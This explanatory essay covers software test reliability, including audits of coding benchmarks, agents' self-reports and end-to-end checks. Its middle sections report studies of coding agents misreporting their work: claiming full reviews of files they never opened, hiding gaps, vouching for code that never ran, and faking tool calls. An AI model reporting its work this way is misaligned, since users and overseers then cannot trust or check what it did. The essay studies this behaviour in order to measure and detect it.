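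Benchmarks that don't use tests from pull requests have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) reports running deliberately chosen answers through the official checks of several benchmarks. On Agents' Last Exam, the checks for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, which gave different verdicts on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks.

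### Why the audits disagree

The audits use different denominators. Yao and colleagues count passing attempts, while OpenAI counts tasks, and its February audit counts only tasks that a model often failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which compares audits of older repair tools and newer agents, also gives changing denominators as a reason a single detection rate is not enough to guide decisions.

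Three of the audits are more directly comparable because they all estimated how many passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. The estimates of *f* again assume that every failing patch was wrong.

| Audit | Agents | Wrong, as a share of passes | Estimated *f* | When a patch counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | 11.0% | 13% | Researchers were certain it was wrong (extrapolated from a sample) |
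| Yao and colleagues | 1, run twice | 7.6% | 24% | It failed a new test that a second agent traced to the task statement |
| Yu and colleagues | 30 | 19.8% | 36% | It failed any new test based on the reference solution |

The estimate of *f* is higher where the standard for calling a patch wrong is looser. Other differences, such as the skill of the auditing model, also affect the estimate. PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which may have missed mistakes that GPT-5.5 would find.

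The results of the SWE-bench Pro audits differ even more on weak tests. Yao and colleagues refuted 29.2% of passing attempts on it. In OpenAI's July audit, the engineers chose weak tests as the main problem more often than any other for 9.4% of tasks, and the agents did so for only 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, lists insufficient tests as the main defect in 34 of 731 tasks (4.7%). But *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that lenient tests were the most common problem in an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task required letting people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one.

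The figures are probably low partly because weak tests are hard to recognise without seeing a wrong patch that passes them. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, Yao and colleagues also had an agent write extra tests using only the task materials, before it saw any patches. These tests caught only 13.4% of the patches that the full audit refuted. A reviewer who reads only the task would probably miss many of these weaknesses too.

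TestJack may also refute correct solutions. No human takes part in its verdicts, and it checks each new test against only one known correct solution, the reference. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that test suites written by language models accepted only 4–44% of correct solutions unless researchers first discarded the suites that rejected a known correct one. TestJack's check against the reference is a similar filter, but a test can pass it and still reject a different, equally valid approach.

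The results of TestJack's cheaper version add to this doubt. It audits up to three patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, which cut costs by 85% on the same three benchmarks. It refuted 1,863 patches, while the full audit refuted 1,265, and only about 916 patches were in both groups. So the full audit accepted about half of the patches that the cheaper version refuted. If the cheaper version is right about those patches, 34.4% is too low. If it is wrong, tests written and reviewed by the same agents can reject a lot of correct work, and 34.4% may be too high.

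Yao and colleagues mostly blame unclear task statements, which they found in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. One task adds a flag to show that a text display is "following the end" of a log, but its statement doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false in that case, while all 30 patches they audited set it to true. Under TestJack's rule, the statement is at fault if it omits a requirement that most models fail to meet. But models can share a mistake, so the rule may excuse some wrong patches.

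Models that judge whether tests are too strict can also be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests human reviewers had found too strict, and only 4% of tasks known to be fine. But at least 90% of the top submissions had solved each of those fine tasks, so the judges may make more mistakes on harder ones. Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 tasks that automatic audits had flagged, and the engineers did not confirm the flags on 45 of them. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym, described in the previous section, both model auditors called 172 patches wrong without any test run to prove it.

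### Comparing models and reading a score

The two kinds of error shift a score in opposite directions. The leading agent in Yu and colleagues' study scored 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified. If their stricter tests are right and no correct patch failed, it solved 62%. If instead every pass was correct and the agent lost 12 points to unfair tests, it solved 91%. If both corrections are right, it solved 74%, which is fairly close to the original score only because the errors happen to offset each other. A score of 78.8% is therefore poor evidence that an agent would correctly fix about four in five such issues.

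Comparisons between models are less sensitive to these errors. If *c* is the share of tasks that a model really solves and *s* the chance that a correct patch passes, its expected score is *cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*. When two models face the same *s* and *f*, the difference between their scores is

(*c*₁ − *c*₂)(*s* − *f*)

If a benchmark passes 90% of right solutions (*s* = 0.9) and 25% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.25), a real difference of 10 points between two models shows up as 6.5 points. The better model still scores higher.

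In practice, *s* and *f* vary between models. The four leading agents in Yu and colleagues' study initially scored within 2 points of each other. Under stricter tests they lost 12.0 to 16.6 points, and the leader dropped to fifth. Larger gaps are more robust. The three agents that Wang and colleagues studied scored 62.2%, 60.2% and 53.0%. They stayed in that order when the researchers ran all the developers' tests, and even when the researchers removed every patch that behaved differently from the reference solution.

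Strict tests can also favour a model that has memorised details of a project over an equally capable model that hasn't. SWE-bench uses public code, so a model's training data may include the reference solution and the details that a strict test requires. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

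Flawed tasks matter most when models are close to the maximum score. If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, a perfect programmer with no knowledge of the reference solutions would score 83.6%. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's February audit, which left little room for greater skill to raise it.

Repairing a benchmark can restore some of that room. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks. When one of them edited a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution had to solve it from the new text and pass the hidden tests. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions didn't state. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main changes were to the grading set-up or environment,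 so the total of 480 is not a count of unfair tests.

On the remaining 642 tasks, eleven systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. The tests can have failed very few correct solutions from the top system. They could still have passed many wrong ones, because the engineers discarded tasks whose tests they recognised as weak but wrote almost no new tests for the rest. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 harder tasks, on which the same systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0%. This wider range separates the systems more clearly, but each task is worth almost 2 points, so a few wrong verdicts could change the order of systems with similar scores.

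## How far can an agent's own report of success be trusted?

Benchmarks have hidden tests, but people who give an agent a task at work and don't read the code often have only its final message to go by, such as "Done, all tests pass." Unlike an exit code, this message follows no fixed rules, and the agent can claim more than it observed.

Suppose someone asks an agent to change the nightly backup script on two servers so that it checks each dump by restoring it. The agent replies that backups are now verified and all tests pass. The same words could be accurate or misleading. The agent may never have run the tests, in which case its command log contradicts the reply. It may have restored a small invented sample and inferred that the real dumps will load too. Or the reply may be true of one server but omit that the other still runs the old script.

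### What agents get wrong about their own work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 annotations of agents misreporting their work. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or corrected it. Two of the researchers independently compared each claim with the session's record of commands and output. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.76. They classified 339 claims and left out 56 that the records could not settle.

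| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh, but the page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed silent audio on one component without isolating it |
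| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that its fix was on a pull request that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed |

(Some claims belong to more than one category.)

In 110 of the overstated reports of success, the agent said the work was complete when part of it was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. In one of those 56, an agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried to start it.

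The 69.3% is a share of only the claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users may notice a missing feature more easily than a wrong explanation, so the mix among unnoticed claims could be quite different.

### 225 passing tests and the wrong branch

In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to bring an existing pull request up to date. The pull request took its code from a branch in the contributor's *fork*, a personal copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed.

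The passing tests were evidence about the merged code, and the successful push showed that this code had reached a server, but neither was evidence about the pull request. Comparing the pull request's latest commit with the one the agent had just made would have exposed the mistake.

The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed to a branch with the expected name, but again in the wrong place. After that it found the fork and pushed there, and this time it checked that the pull request pointed to the new commit and could be merged.

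Across 286 cases, dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. One case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and checking, and any harm from false claims that nobody noticed.

### A share of failures is not a share of reports

To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues also sampled 435 reports at random, whether or not anybody had complained, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Unfaithful claims included those that went beyond what the records supported. Some of these may have been true, so the share of reports containing a falsehood may be lower than 37%. The figure also doesn't measure how many tasks failed. The error rates that the paper gives for its detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 individual claims (21%) were unfaithful.

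Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claimed success when they had failed. In customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, they did so in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones. The figure was 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, but the domains also differ in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap. In a test with older models on personal apps, agents claimed success in 75.8% of failures with an explicit verdict.

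As with a passing test suite, how often "done" is wrong depends partly on how often agents succeed. Across all three τ²-bench domains, agents falsely claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failures (36%). If they also claimed success in all 8,146 of their successes, only 7% of their claims were false. On harder tasks, where agents succeed 30% of the time, 45% of the claims would be false if agents still claimed success in 36% of failures.

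### Reading one file and claiming 240

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures agents' claims about the work they did, regardless of whether the result was right. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews between 100 and 519 files, writes a one-page brief and states how it scoped the review. A program searches everything the agent's tools returned and counts a file as touched if it finds at least one line that appears only in that file, so even a partial read counts.

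If the agent missed any file, a language model compares the agent's report with the list of files touched and classifies the report as falsely claiming a full review, not disclosing the gap, or admitting it. The study counts the first two as misleading. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 mathematical proofs and reported reading all of them in full. GPT-5.6 Terra opened 136 of 221 code files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true but hid the fact that it hadn't opened 85 of them.

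The twelve models missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), and their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. The third and fourth columns of the table are also shares of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Didn't disclose the gap | Misleading, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 36% |
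| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 62% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 74% |
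| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 85% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually left the gap out, so a count of false statements alone would make it look much more reliable than it was. (Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its row isn't fully comparable.)

The unread files mattered because Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in them, including a nightly backup that reported success although its remote copy had failed for weeks. Grok-4.6 missed this defect in a run where it claimed to have read every ticket and linked record but had opened 106 of 519 files. Across all models, runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

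In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited *subagents*, additional agents that do part of the work. Requiring them reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%, so the researchers conclude that subagents don't improve honesty. But the share of all runs with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

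These rates are specific to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small repositories and one-line instructions. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut.

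### Admissions of failure held up

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with the record of what they had done. The record contradicted 9 reports (15%), all of them among the 40 that claimed completion. The other 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure.

An agent's admission of a gap therefore seems much more reliable than its claim of success. But with only 21 reports, finding no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. A report that claims less also gives an auditor less to contradict.

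In four of the nine contradicted reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required files for both sample cases, but the program it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another case, GPT-5.5 described improvements from a fourth round of work, but the version selected for delivery came from the third.

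Wang, Qian and colleagues didn't count a report as contradicted merely because the agent's work failed the hidden cases, so the 15% is not the share of reports that accompanied bad work. The work often failed those cases, and the average score on tasks that required a new agent was 11.2 out of 100.

An agent can also truthfully report that its tests passed when its work is wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of the failed attempts by ten models followed a local test run with no failures.

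### Does training reward the appearance of completion?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. On easy tasks, agents that claim to have finished generally have, but finishing a tedious task takes much more work than claiming to. If a grader can't tell the difference, it may score a confident summary higher than an honest report that something is missing. Another possibility is that the training tasks were easy enough for agents to finish what they claimed, so they never learned to report exceptions.

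The researchers tested only finished models, so they did not establish whether this pressure causes overclaiming. An agent that loses track of which files it has opened might make many of the same false claims. The most direct support they cite comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, but nobody knows what the figure would have been without that training.

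Rewarding accurate reports is harder than punishing false ones, because an agent can avoid false claims by saying almost nothing. Yang and colleagues propose giving a grader three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one overcautious, to see whether it rates the accurate one highest. Whether training on such feedback would make agents report more accurately without slowing their work is also untested.

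### Using another model to check the claims

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the earlier record of the session. They also gave the model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The counts below were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged | Sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
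| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87%) | 42 of 1,872 (2%) |
| Simple question | 289 of 484 (60%) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) |

Advani's results with model judges were much worse. Given a real success and a false one, the best judge would pick out the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing phrases made the judges more likely to rate a task as complete, whether or not it was.

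The judges were older models, but the tasks also differed. Advani determined the right answer from the final state of a database, whereas Yang and colleagues relied on annotators who read the same records as FaithDetector. FaithDetector can detect that an agent never ran a command, but neither it nor the annotators could have found a failure that left no trace in the records.

### What makes a report checkable

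The backup agent could more usefully report, "I ran `./restore_test.sh nightly.sql.gz` at commit 4f2c9a1. It restored 48,210 of 48,210 orders and returned 0. I have not run it on the second server." Another person can repeat that command on that version and see that the second server still needs to be checked.

The exact command shows whether a failing test could have changed the exit code. For example, `pytest || true` returns zero even when tests fail, so *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, rejects claims of passing tests based on it. Even an accepted claim proves only that the stated command ran and returned zero, which can happen without any tests running.

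A command's output shows how much it checked, unless the agent has shortened it. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line with the counts (236 files checked, no fixes applied), then reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error, and its output showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.

If an agent's report doesn't say which version of the code was checked, even real output in it may come from the wrong version. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had examined an older commit.

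An agent can invent a command's output as easily as a summary, so it also matters who recorded the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts from OpenAI's July 2026 security incident showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The command, output and commit are much stronger evidence if they come from a log that the agent cannot edit.

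## What does an end-to-end check add, and what does it cost?

A log that the agent cannot edit shows which commands ran and what they printed, but not whether an operator could restore the orders from the nightly backup. An end-to-end check tests this by carrying out the whole task and examining the result. The classic argument for such checks comes from a paper about computer networks.

### Copying a file carefully

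Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. On A, it reads the file from disk and hands it to the network, which splits it into packets and carries them to B. There, another part of the program writes the file to disk. Several things can damage the file on the way:

- A's disk returns wrong data.
- The software on either computer makes a mistake while copying the data.
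- A processor or memory chip has a momentary error.
- The network loses, alters or duplicates a packet.
- One of the computers crashes partway through.

A perfectly reliable network would remove only the fourth of the five dangers, so the program would still need its own check. Saltzer and colleagues propose storing a checksum with the original file. A checksum is a short number calculated from the file's contents that almost always changes if they do. After writing the file, B reads it back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A for comparison. If the two checksums differ, the program starts again. This comparison checks for damage at any stage, including kinds that nobody foresaw. B has to read the file back because a checksum of the data as it arrived would miss a mistake in writing it to disk.

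The paper's general claim is that only the application at the two ends has enough information to make such a check complete. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent a confirmation when it had delivered a message to the destination computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the computer had acted on the message. The web response "202 Accepted" also doesn't show whether the server has carried out the request.

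A network at M.I.T. checked every packet on each link between gateways, the computers that join local networks. Programmers knew about these checks, so they assumed the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory, and one gateway began to swap two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. People repeatedly sent an operating system's source code through this gateway, which corrupted some of the files. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

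### What checks along the way are still good for

If a program checks a file only after copying it, an unreliable network can make copying impractically slow. In Saltzer and colleagues' example, the network loses one message in a hundred. A file that needs 100 messages arrives complete 37% of the time, so the program needs about three attempts on average. A file that needs 1,000 messages would take about 23,000 attempts. Resending each lost message immediately avoids this, and the resending doesn't have to work perfectly because the final check will detect any remaining errors.

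Saltzer and colleagues justify the lower-level checks by this saving alone, but such checks can also help locate a fault. Two failed transfers of the same file suggest that some part of the system needs repair, but the final checksum doesn't show which. A record of damaged packets on each link can narrow the search, though it would not have helped at M.I.T., where the damage happened between the links.

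### Restoring the nightly backup

The nightly backup is a similar transfer that ends in a working database. An end-to-end check of it has four steps:

1. Fetch the file from the machine that would supply it after a real loss, and load it into an empty database.
2. Count the rows in every table and compare the counts with those of the source.
3. Calculate a checksum over the rows of each table, in a fixed order, and compare those too.
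4. Run a query that the application needs, such as yesterday's orders with each customer's name and the total price.

The first step is not enough by itself. The 20-byte archive from the second section loads without an error, because it contains no commands that could fail. By default, PostgreSQL's loading program, `psql`, also continues after an error and then returns zero, so the check has to set `psql`'s `ON_ERROR_STOP` option.

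Steps 2 and 3 need figures from the moment the dump began. If customers have placed orders since then, a good backup will have fewer rows than the live database and fail the comparison. To avoid these false failures, PostgreSQL lets the dump and the counting program share a *snapshot*, a frozen view of the data.

| Fault | Does the restore check detect it? |
|---|---|
| An expired password left an empty archive | Yes, the tables are missing |
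| The connection dropped halfway through | Yes, rows or whole tables are missing |
| Garbled line breaks make the dump impossible to load | Yes, loading stops with an error |
| The copy has a price of zero for every order | Yes, the checksums differ, although the row counts agree |
| A setting points to a test server with a database of the same name | Only if the check finds the source independently; otherwise it compares the test data with itself |
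| A second server still runs the old script | Only if somebody runs the check there too |
| The prices were already wrong in the source | No, the copy matches |
| A restore takes five hours and the business can survive only two | Only if the check measures the time, with all the data and on similar hardware |

The result of the check also depends on where it runs. `pg_dump` doesn't save the database's user accounts, so a restore can succeed on a spare server that already has them but run into errors on a new machine. A failed check comes too late if the script has already overwritten yesterday's good copy, so the script should keep the old file until the new one passes.

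### Tests written from the user's side

In an acceptance test, the choice of which results to examine starts with the person who asked for the work. Leanpub's *Part 2* describes developers and customers working through concrete examples together, so that misunderstandings come up early and customers think harder about unusual cases. Boehm's customer wanted status queries answered in two seconds, and might have said so if asked what should happen when an operator typed one in.

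The BCS slides for *acceptance testing for continuous delivery* advise writing such tests in the language of the problem and stating what the system should do, not how. For the backup, a test could read: "The shop took order 1042 yesterday, for two lamps. The database server is lost. An operator restores last night's copy on a new machine. Order 1042 still shows two lamps and the right customer." The test doesn't mention `pg_dump` or `gzip`, so it stays valid if a developer rewrites the script in another language. Bender (2016), in Google's series of one-page articles, *Testing on the Toilet*, similarly recommends checking that a login succeeds without depending on the exact messages or layout.

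End-to-end tests can expose mistakes in how the parts of a program fit together. In *Thoughts on end-to-end testing through the UI*, a developer recalls an application that worked as long as users filled in its fields from top to bottom. When a user started at the bottom, the application sent tens of millions of dollars to the wrong company. The fault was in the connections between the screen and the rest of the program. Another application passed its acceptance tests with an imitation of a messaging system, but didn't work at all when the team deployed it.

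A test can run the whole system without checking the final result. *When you don't want your end-to-ends to get to the end* (2017) describes a service that sends alerts to potentially millions of devices. Its end-to-end test submitted a fake message, then looked in a database that the service used to prevent duplicate alerts. The test used that database as a proxy for whether the alert had gone out, but the proxy turned out to be inaccurate.

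### Examining an agent's work in a running system

Evaluations of AI agents check end results in several ways. SWE-Lancer (2025) takes its tasks from paid freelance jobs and uses tests that operate the application through a browser. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and checks the resulting state of the system. One task requires a text classifier that stays within a size limit and reaches a minimum accuracy. The τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. This comparison catches an agent that falsely claims to have booked a flight, but by itself it would miss one that booked the right flight and told the passenger the wrong departure time.

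*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much end-to-end tests add to smaller ones. Agents had to write missing features for nine games built with Unreal Engine 5, a widely used system for making games. In a multiplayer game, a server holds the official state and sends updates to each player's copy. When one player hits another, a unit test can check the damage calculation, and an integration test can check that a character in a single game world loses health. Only a session with a server and a second player's copy can show that the other player sees the loss.

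Eleven combinations of model and agent software attempted each of the 110 tasks once. The researchers then ran hidden tests of all three kinds. Of the 493 submissions that passed all the smaller tests, 209 (42%) failed at least one end-to-end test. This overstates how much end-to-end tests add, because some tasks had no integration tests. On the tasks that had them, the figure was 69 of 269 (26%).

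La and colleagues had also told the agents not to run the engine's editor or its automated tests, so the only feedback the agents got was whether the code compiled. Agents allowed to start the game might have found and fixed some of these faults. The result is still fairly strong evidence of what the smaller tests miss. Two experts reviewed 195 submissions against the task descriptions and upheld every verdict. Without the end-to-end tests, every combination would have scored between 12.7 and 20.9 points higher, and the ranking would have changed.

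Even these sessions differ from real play, because the server and the other players' copies run in one process on one machine. A feature that fails only on a slow connection could still pass.

### Slow, fragile and hard to interpret

Every step of an end-to-end check can fail for reasons unrelated to the change under test. If a check has 20 steps and each works 99.5% of the time, a correct system will still fail about 10% of runs (1 − 0.995²⁰). Repeating a failed check once cuts these false failures to about 1%, but has the same drawback as rerunning a flaky test.

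In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Graves calls a test more *faithful* the more its surroundings resemble the live system, with the same programs, settings and services. Listfield reported that larger tests of this kind also tend to be flakier. Testing on the live system is the most faithful, but users already have the new version by then, so the test can't block its release.

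Tests that closely reflect the real system are still hard to replace. According to Graves, configuration changes are the most common cause of Google's major outages, and unit tests can't show that a program will work with its live settings. Stand-ins for a real service also go out of date when the service changes and nobody tells the people whose tests use them.

The checks also need maintenance. Bender advises setting aside at least a week per quarter for each end-to-end test, to deal with slow services and small changes to the screen. At that rate, 13 tests would occupy one engineer full time. A test that runs through several teams' code may also have no clear owner, and Graves warns that nobody may then repair it.

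Tests that work through a program's screen break especially easily, because designers often move or rename parts of the screen without changing what the program does. Graves suggests testing the screen separately and running most end-to-end tests through the program's public interface, the commands that other programs use. Those tests would be more stable, but they would no longer catch a wrongly connected screen like the one that sent the money to another company.

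### How many end-to-end tests to have

*Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests* (Wacker, 2015), also from Google, is the best-known case against relying on such tests. It describes a fictional team, based on real experiences, that builds an online document editor and tests it every night. The team won't call its features complete until 90% of its end-to-end tests pass.

The day before the deadline, 5% of the tests pass because nobody can sign in. The next day, a partner team's faulty version breaks almost everything. The pass rate then stays at 54% for three days while developers look for a bug in saving documents, fix it badly and fix it again. Then lab hardware fails. The team finally reaches 89.54%, rounds it up to 90% and finishes a week late.

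The end-to-end tests did find real bugs before customers could. Wacker argues that this isn't enough, because users benefit only when somebody fixes the bugs. Developers can fix bugs sooner if their tests run fast, give reliable results and show where the fault is, and unit tests are better at all three. If two parts might not work together, a test of just those two will usually expose the problem. He suggests 70% unit tests, 20% integration tests and 10% end-to-end tests as a first guess. *Core Takeaway on Designing Automation Test Suites from «Software Engineering at Google»* (2025) gives a later split of 80%, 15% and 5%, taken from Google's book.

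The story also shows how a pass rate can mislead. If each of the team's tests had 20 steps, and each step worked 99.5% of the time, software with no bugs would pass only about 90% of the tests on average. The team could not have told from the last few percentage points whether it still had bugs to fix.

Some replies dispute how high the costs are. One reader of Wacker's article had run end-to-end tests on 300 machines after every change and got results in 12 minutes. Wacker answered that few teams can afford this, that some can't build their software in 12 minutes, and that he sometimes runs his unit tests a dozen times in that time.

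Others give more weight to the bugs that smaller tests miss. Another reader had seen companies skip end-to-end tests to save time and then release defects that those tests would have caught. The defects cost more than the tests would have. This reader added that Google's users, who mostly don't pay, may be more forgiving than business customers.

The financial exchange LMAX is the usual counterexample. Xebia's *guidelines for a successful test strategy*, by a former employee, reports that LMAX considers a piece of work complete only when each of its acceptance criteria has at least one passing test of the whole system. OpenTable's *Acceptance Now* describes a team that kept only acceptance tests, with no separate unit or integration tests. Both accounts are by people who liked the result, as is Wacker's, which favors the opposite approach. None of the three compares similar teams that tested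 differently.

GameEngineBench gives some firmer evidence. La and colleagues put 567 single faults into correct solutions, and their tests caught 550. End-to-end tests caught 194 that no unit or integration test did, but the published percentages imply that only unit or integration tests caught about 269, nearly half of the 550. Most faults in communication between the server and the players could be caught only by running a full session, whereas integration tests caught more of the mistakes inside a single function. La and colleagues check each requirement with the smallest kind of test that can observe it, so the end-to-end tests were not meant to cover everything. The counts therefore don't show how many faults a larger set of end-to-end tests could have caught, but they do show how well end-to-end and smaller tests can complement each other.

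This favours deciding requirement by requirement over aiming for a fixed ratio. A ratio is also hard to interpret, because one end-to-end test may run as much code as hundreds of unit tests. Wacker himself suggests imagining that you can write only ten end-to-end tests and asking what you would use them for. Pirocanac (2021), also writing for Google, reserves them for the journeys through a product that matter most to its users. The backup has one such journey, the restore. A mistake there can destroy the business's records, so it is probably worth testing end to end even if the test takes a week of work every quarter.

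*Test Pyramid* recommends that when an end-to-end test fails, developers reproduce the fault in a unit test before fixing it. If somebody makes the same mistake again, a fast test will show where it is.

### Checks of the end state can be wrong too

An end-to-end check still needs an oracle. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task. Each program reads the state of the simulated world, which should be an ideal basis for judging the outcome.

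For each of 142 tasks, a language model compared the instruction with the checker's code and proposed situations that the checker might misjudge. It then created those situations in the simulator and ran the unmodified checker on them. A second model, which did not see the code, judged from images of the scene whether the robot had carried out the instruction. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two people confirmed every defect. Of these, 40 caused false passes and 21 caused false fails.

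| Cause | Defects | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | The instruction is to shake a bottle, but lifting it is enough |
| Proxy signal | 16 | The checker reads the command sent to the gripper, not whether the fingers have let go |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | The checker rejects a figure 8 after a half turn, although it looks the same |
| Loose geometry | 10 | The checker accepts too large an area |
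| Transient success | 3 | The checker accepts a stack of blocks that is already toppling |

In one case, the robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The checker reported success as soon as the robot sent the command to open its gripper, while the mouse was still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand. Like the ARPANET's delivery notice, a command to let go doesn't show that anything happened afterwards. Proxy signals were also the only cause that produced both kinds of error (10 false passes and 6 false fails).

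The 49 tasks are about a third of those audited, but far fewer than a third of verdicts were wrong, because robots don't often reach the situations that the audit constructed. Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and used both versions to judge the same attempts by robot-control programs. Up to 9.1% of the verdicts changed, depending on the control program. The programs' rankings stayed the same, but results on single tasks could change greatly. One program's success rate at ringing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because its gripper usually stopped above the bell without touching it.

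End-state checks don't always overstate success. On one of the three benchmarks, the repairs raised every score because the faulty checkers had mostly rejected good work. The true number of defects is probably higher than 61, because the audit can count only the mistakes that its model checked for.

### What the end state leaves out

Even a correct check can miss problems outside what it examines. The restore check only compares two databases, so it would pass even if the script also deleted another team's files or stored the backup where anyone could download it. It also can't detect that the script is so tangled that the next developer won't dare to change it. The check can even create its own risk of exposing data, because it leaves a second copy of every customer's data on a spare server unless somebody deletes it.

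*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of working software that nobody should release. A password manager can have every feature the customer asked for but display saved passwords in plain text. A database migration can produce the right structure but permanently delete records. The password manager would pass a browser test that saves a password and reads it back, and the migration would pass a test that inspects only the new structure.

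A benchmark from the company Surge AI judges more than the result. Each of its 60 tasks has a deliberately vague request and a hidden list of criteria written by engineers. The grader is a language model that reads the record of the agent's session, inspects the code and runs it. In 17 tasks it can also open the application in a browser. It uses the output of ordinary tests as evidence, not as the score. An attempt passes only if it meets all of its task's most serious criteria. Of the 374 such criteria across the benchmark, 203 (54%) concern something other than whether the code works, such as security, maintainability or an honest final report. The best model passed 52.2% of its attempts.

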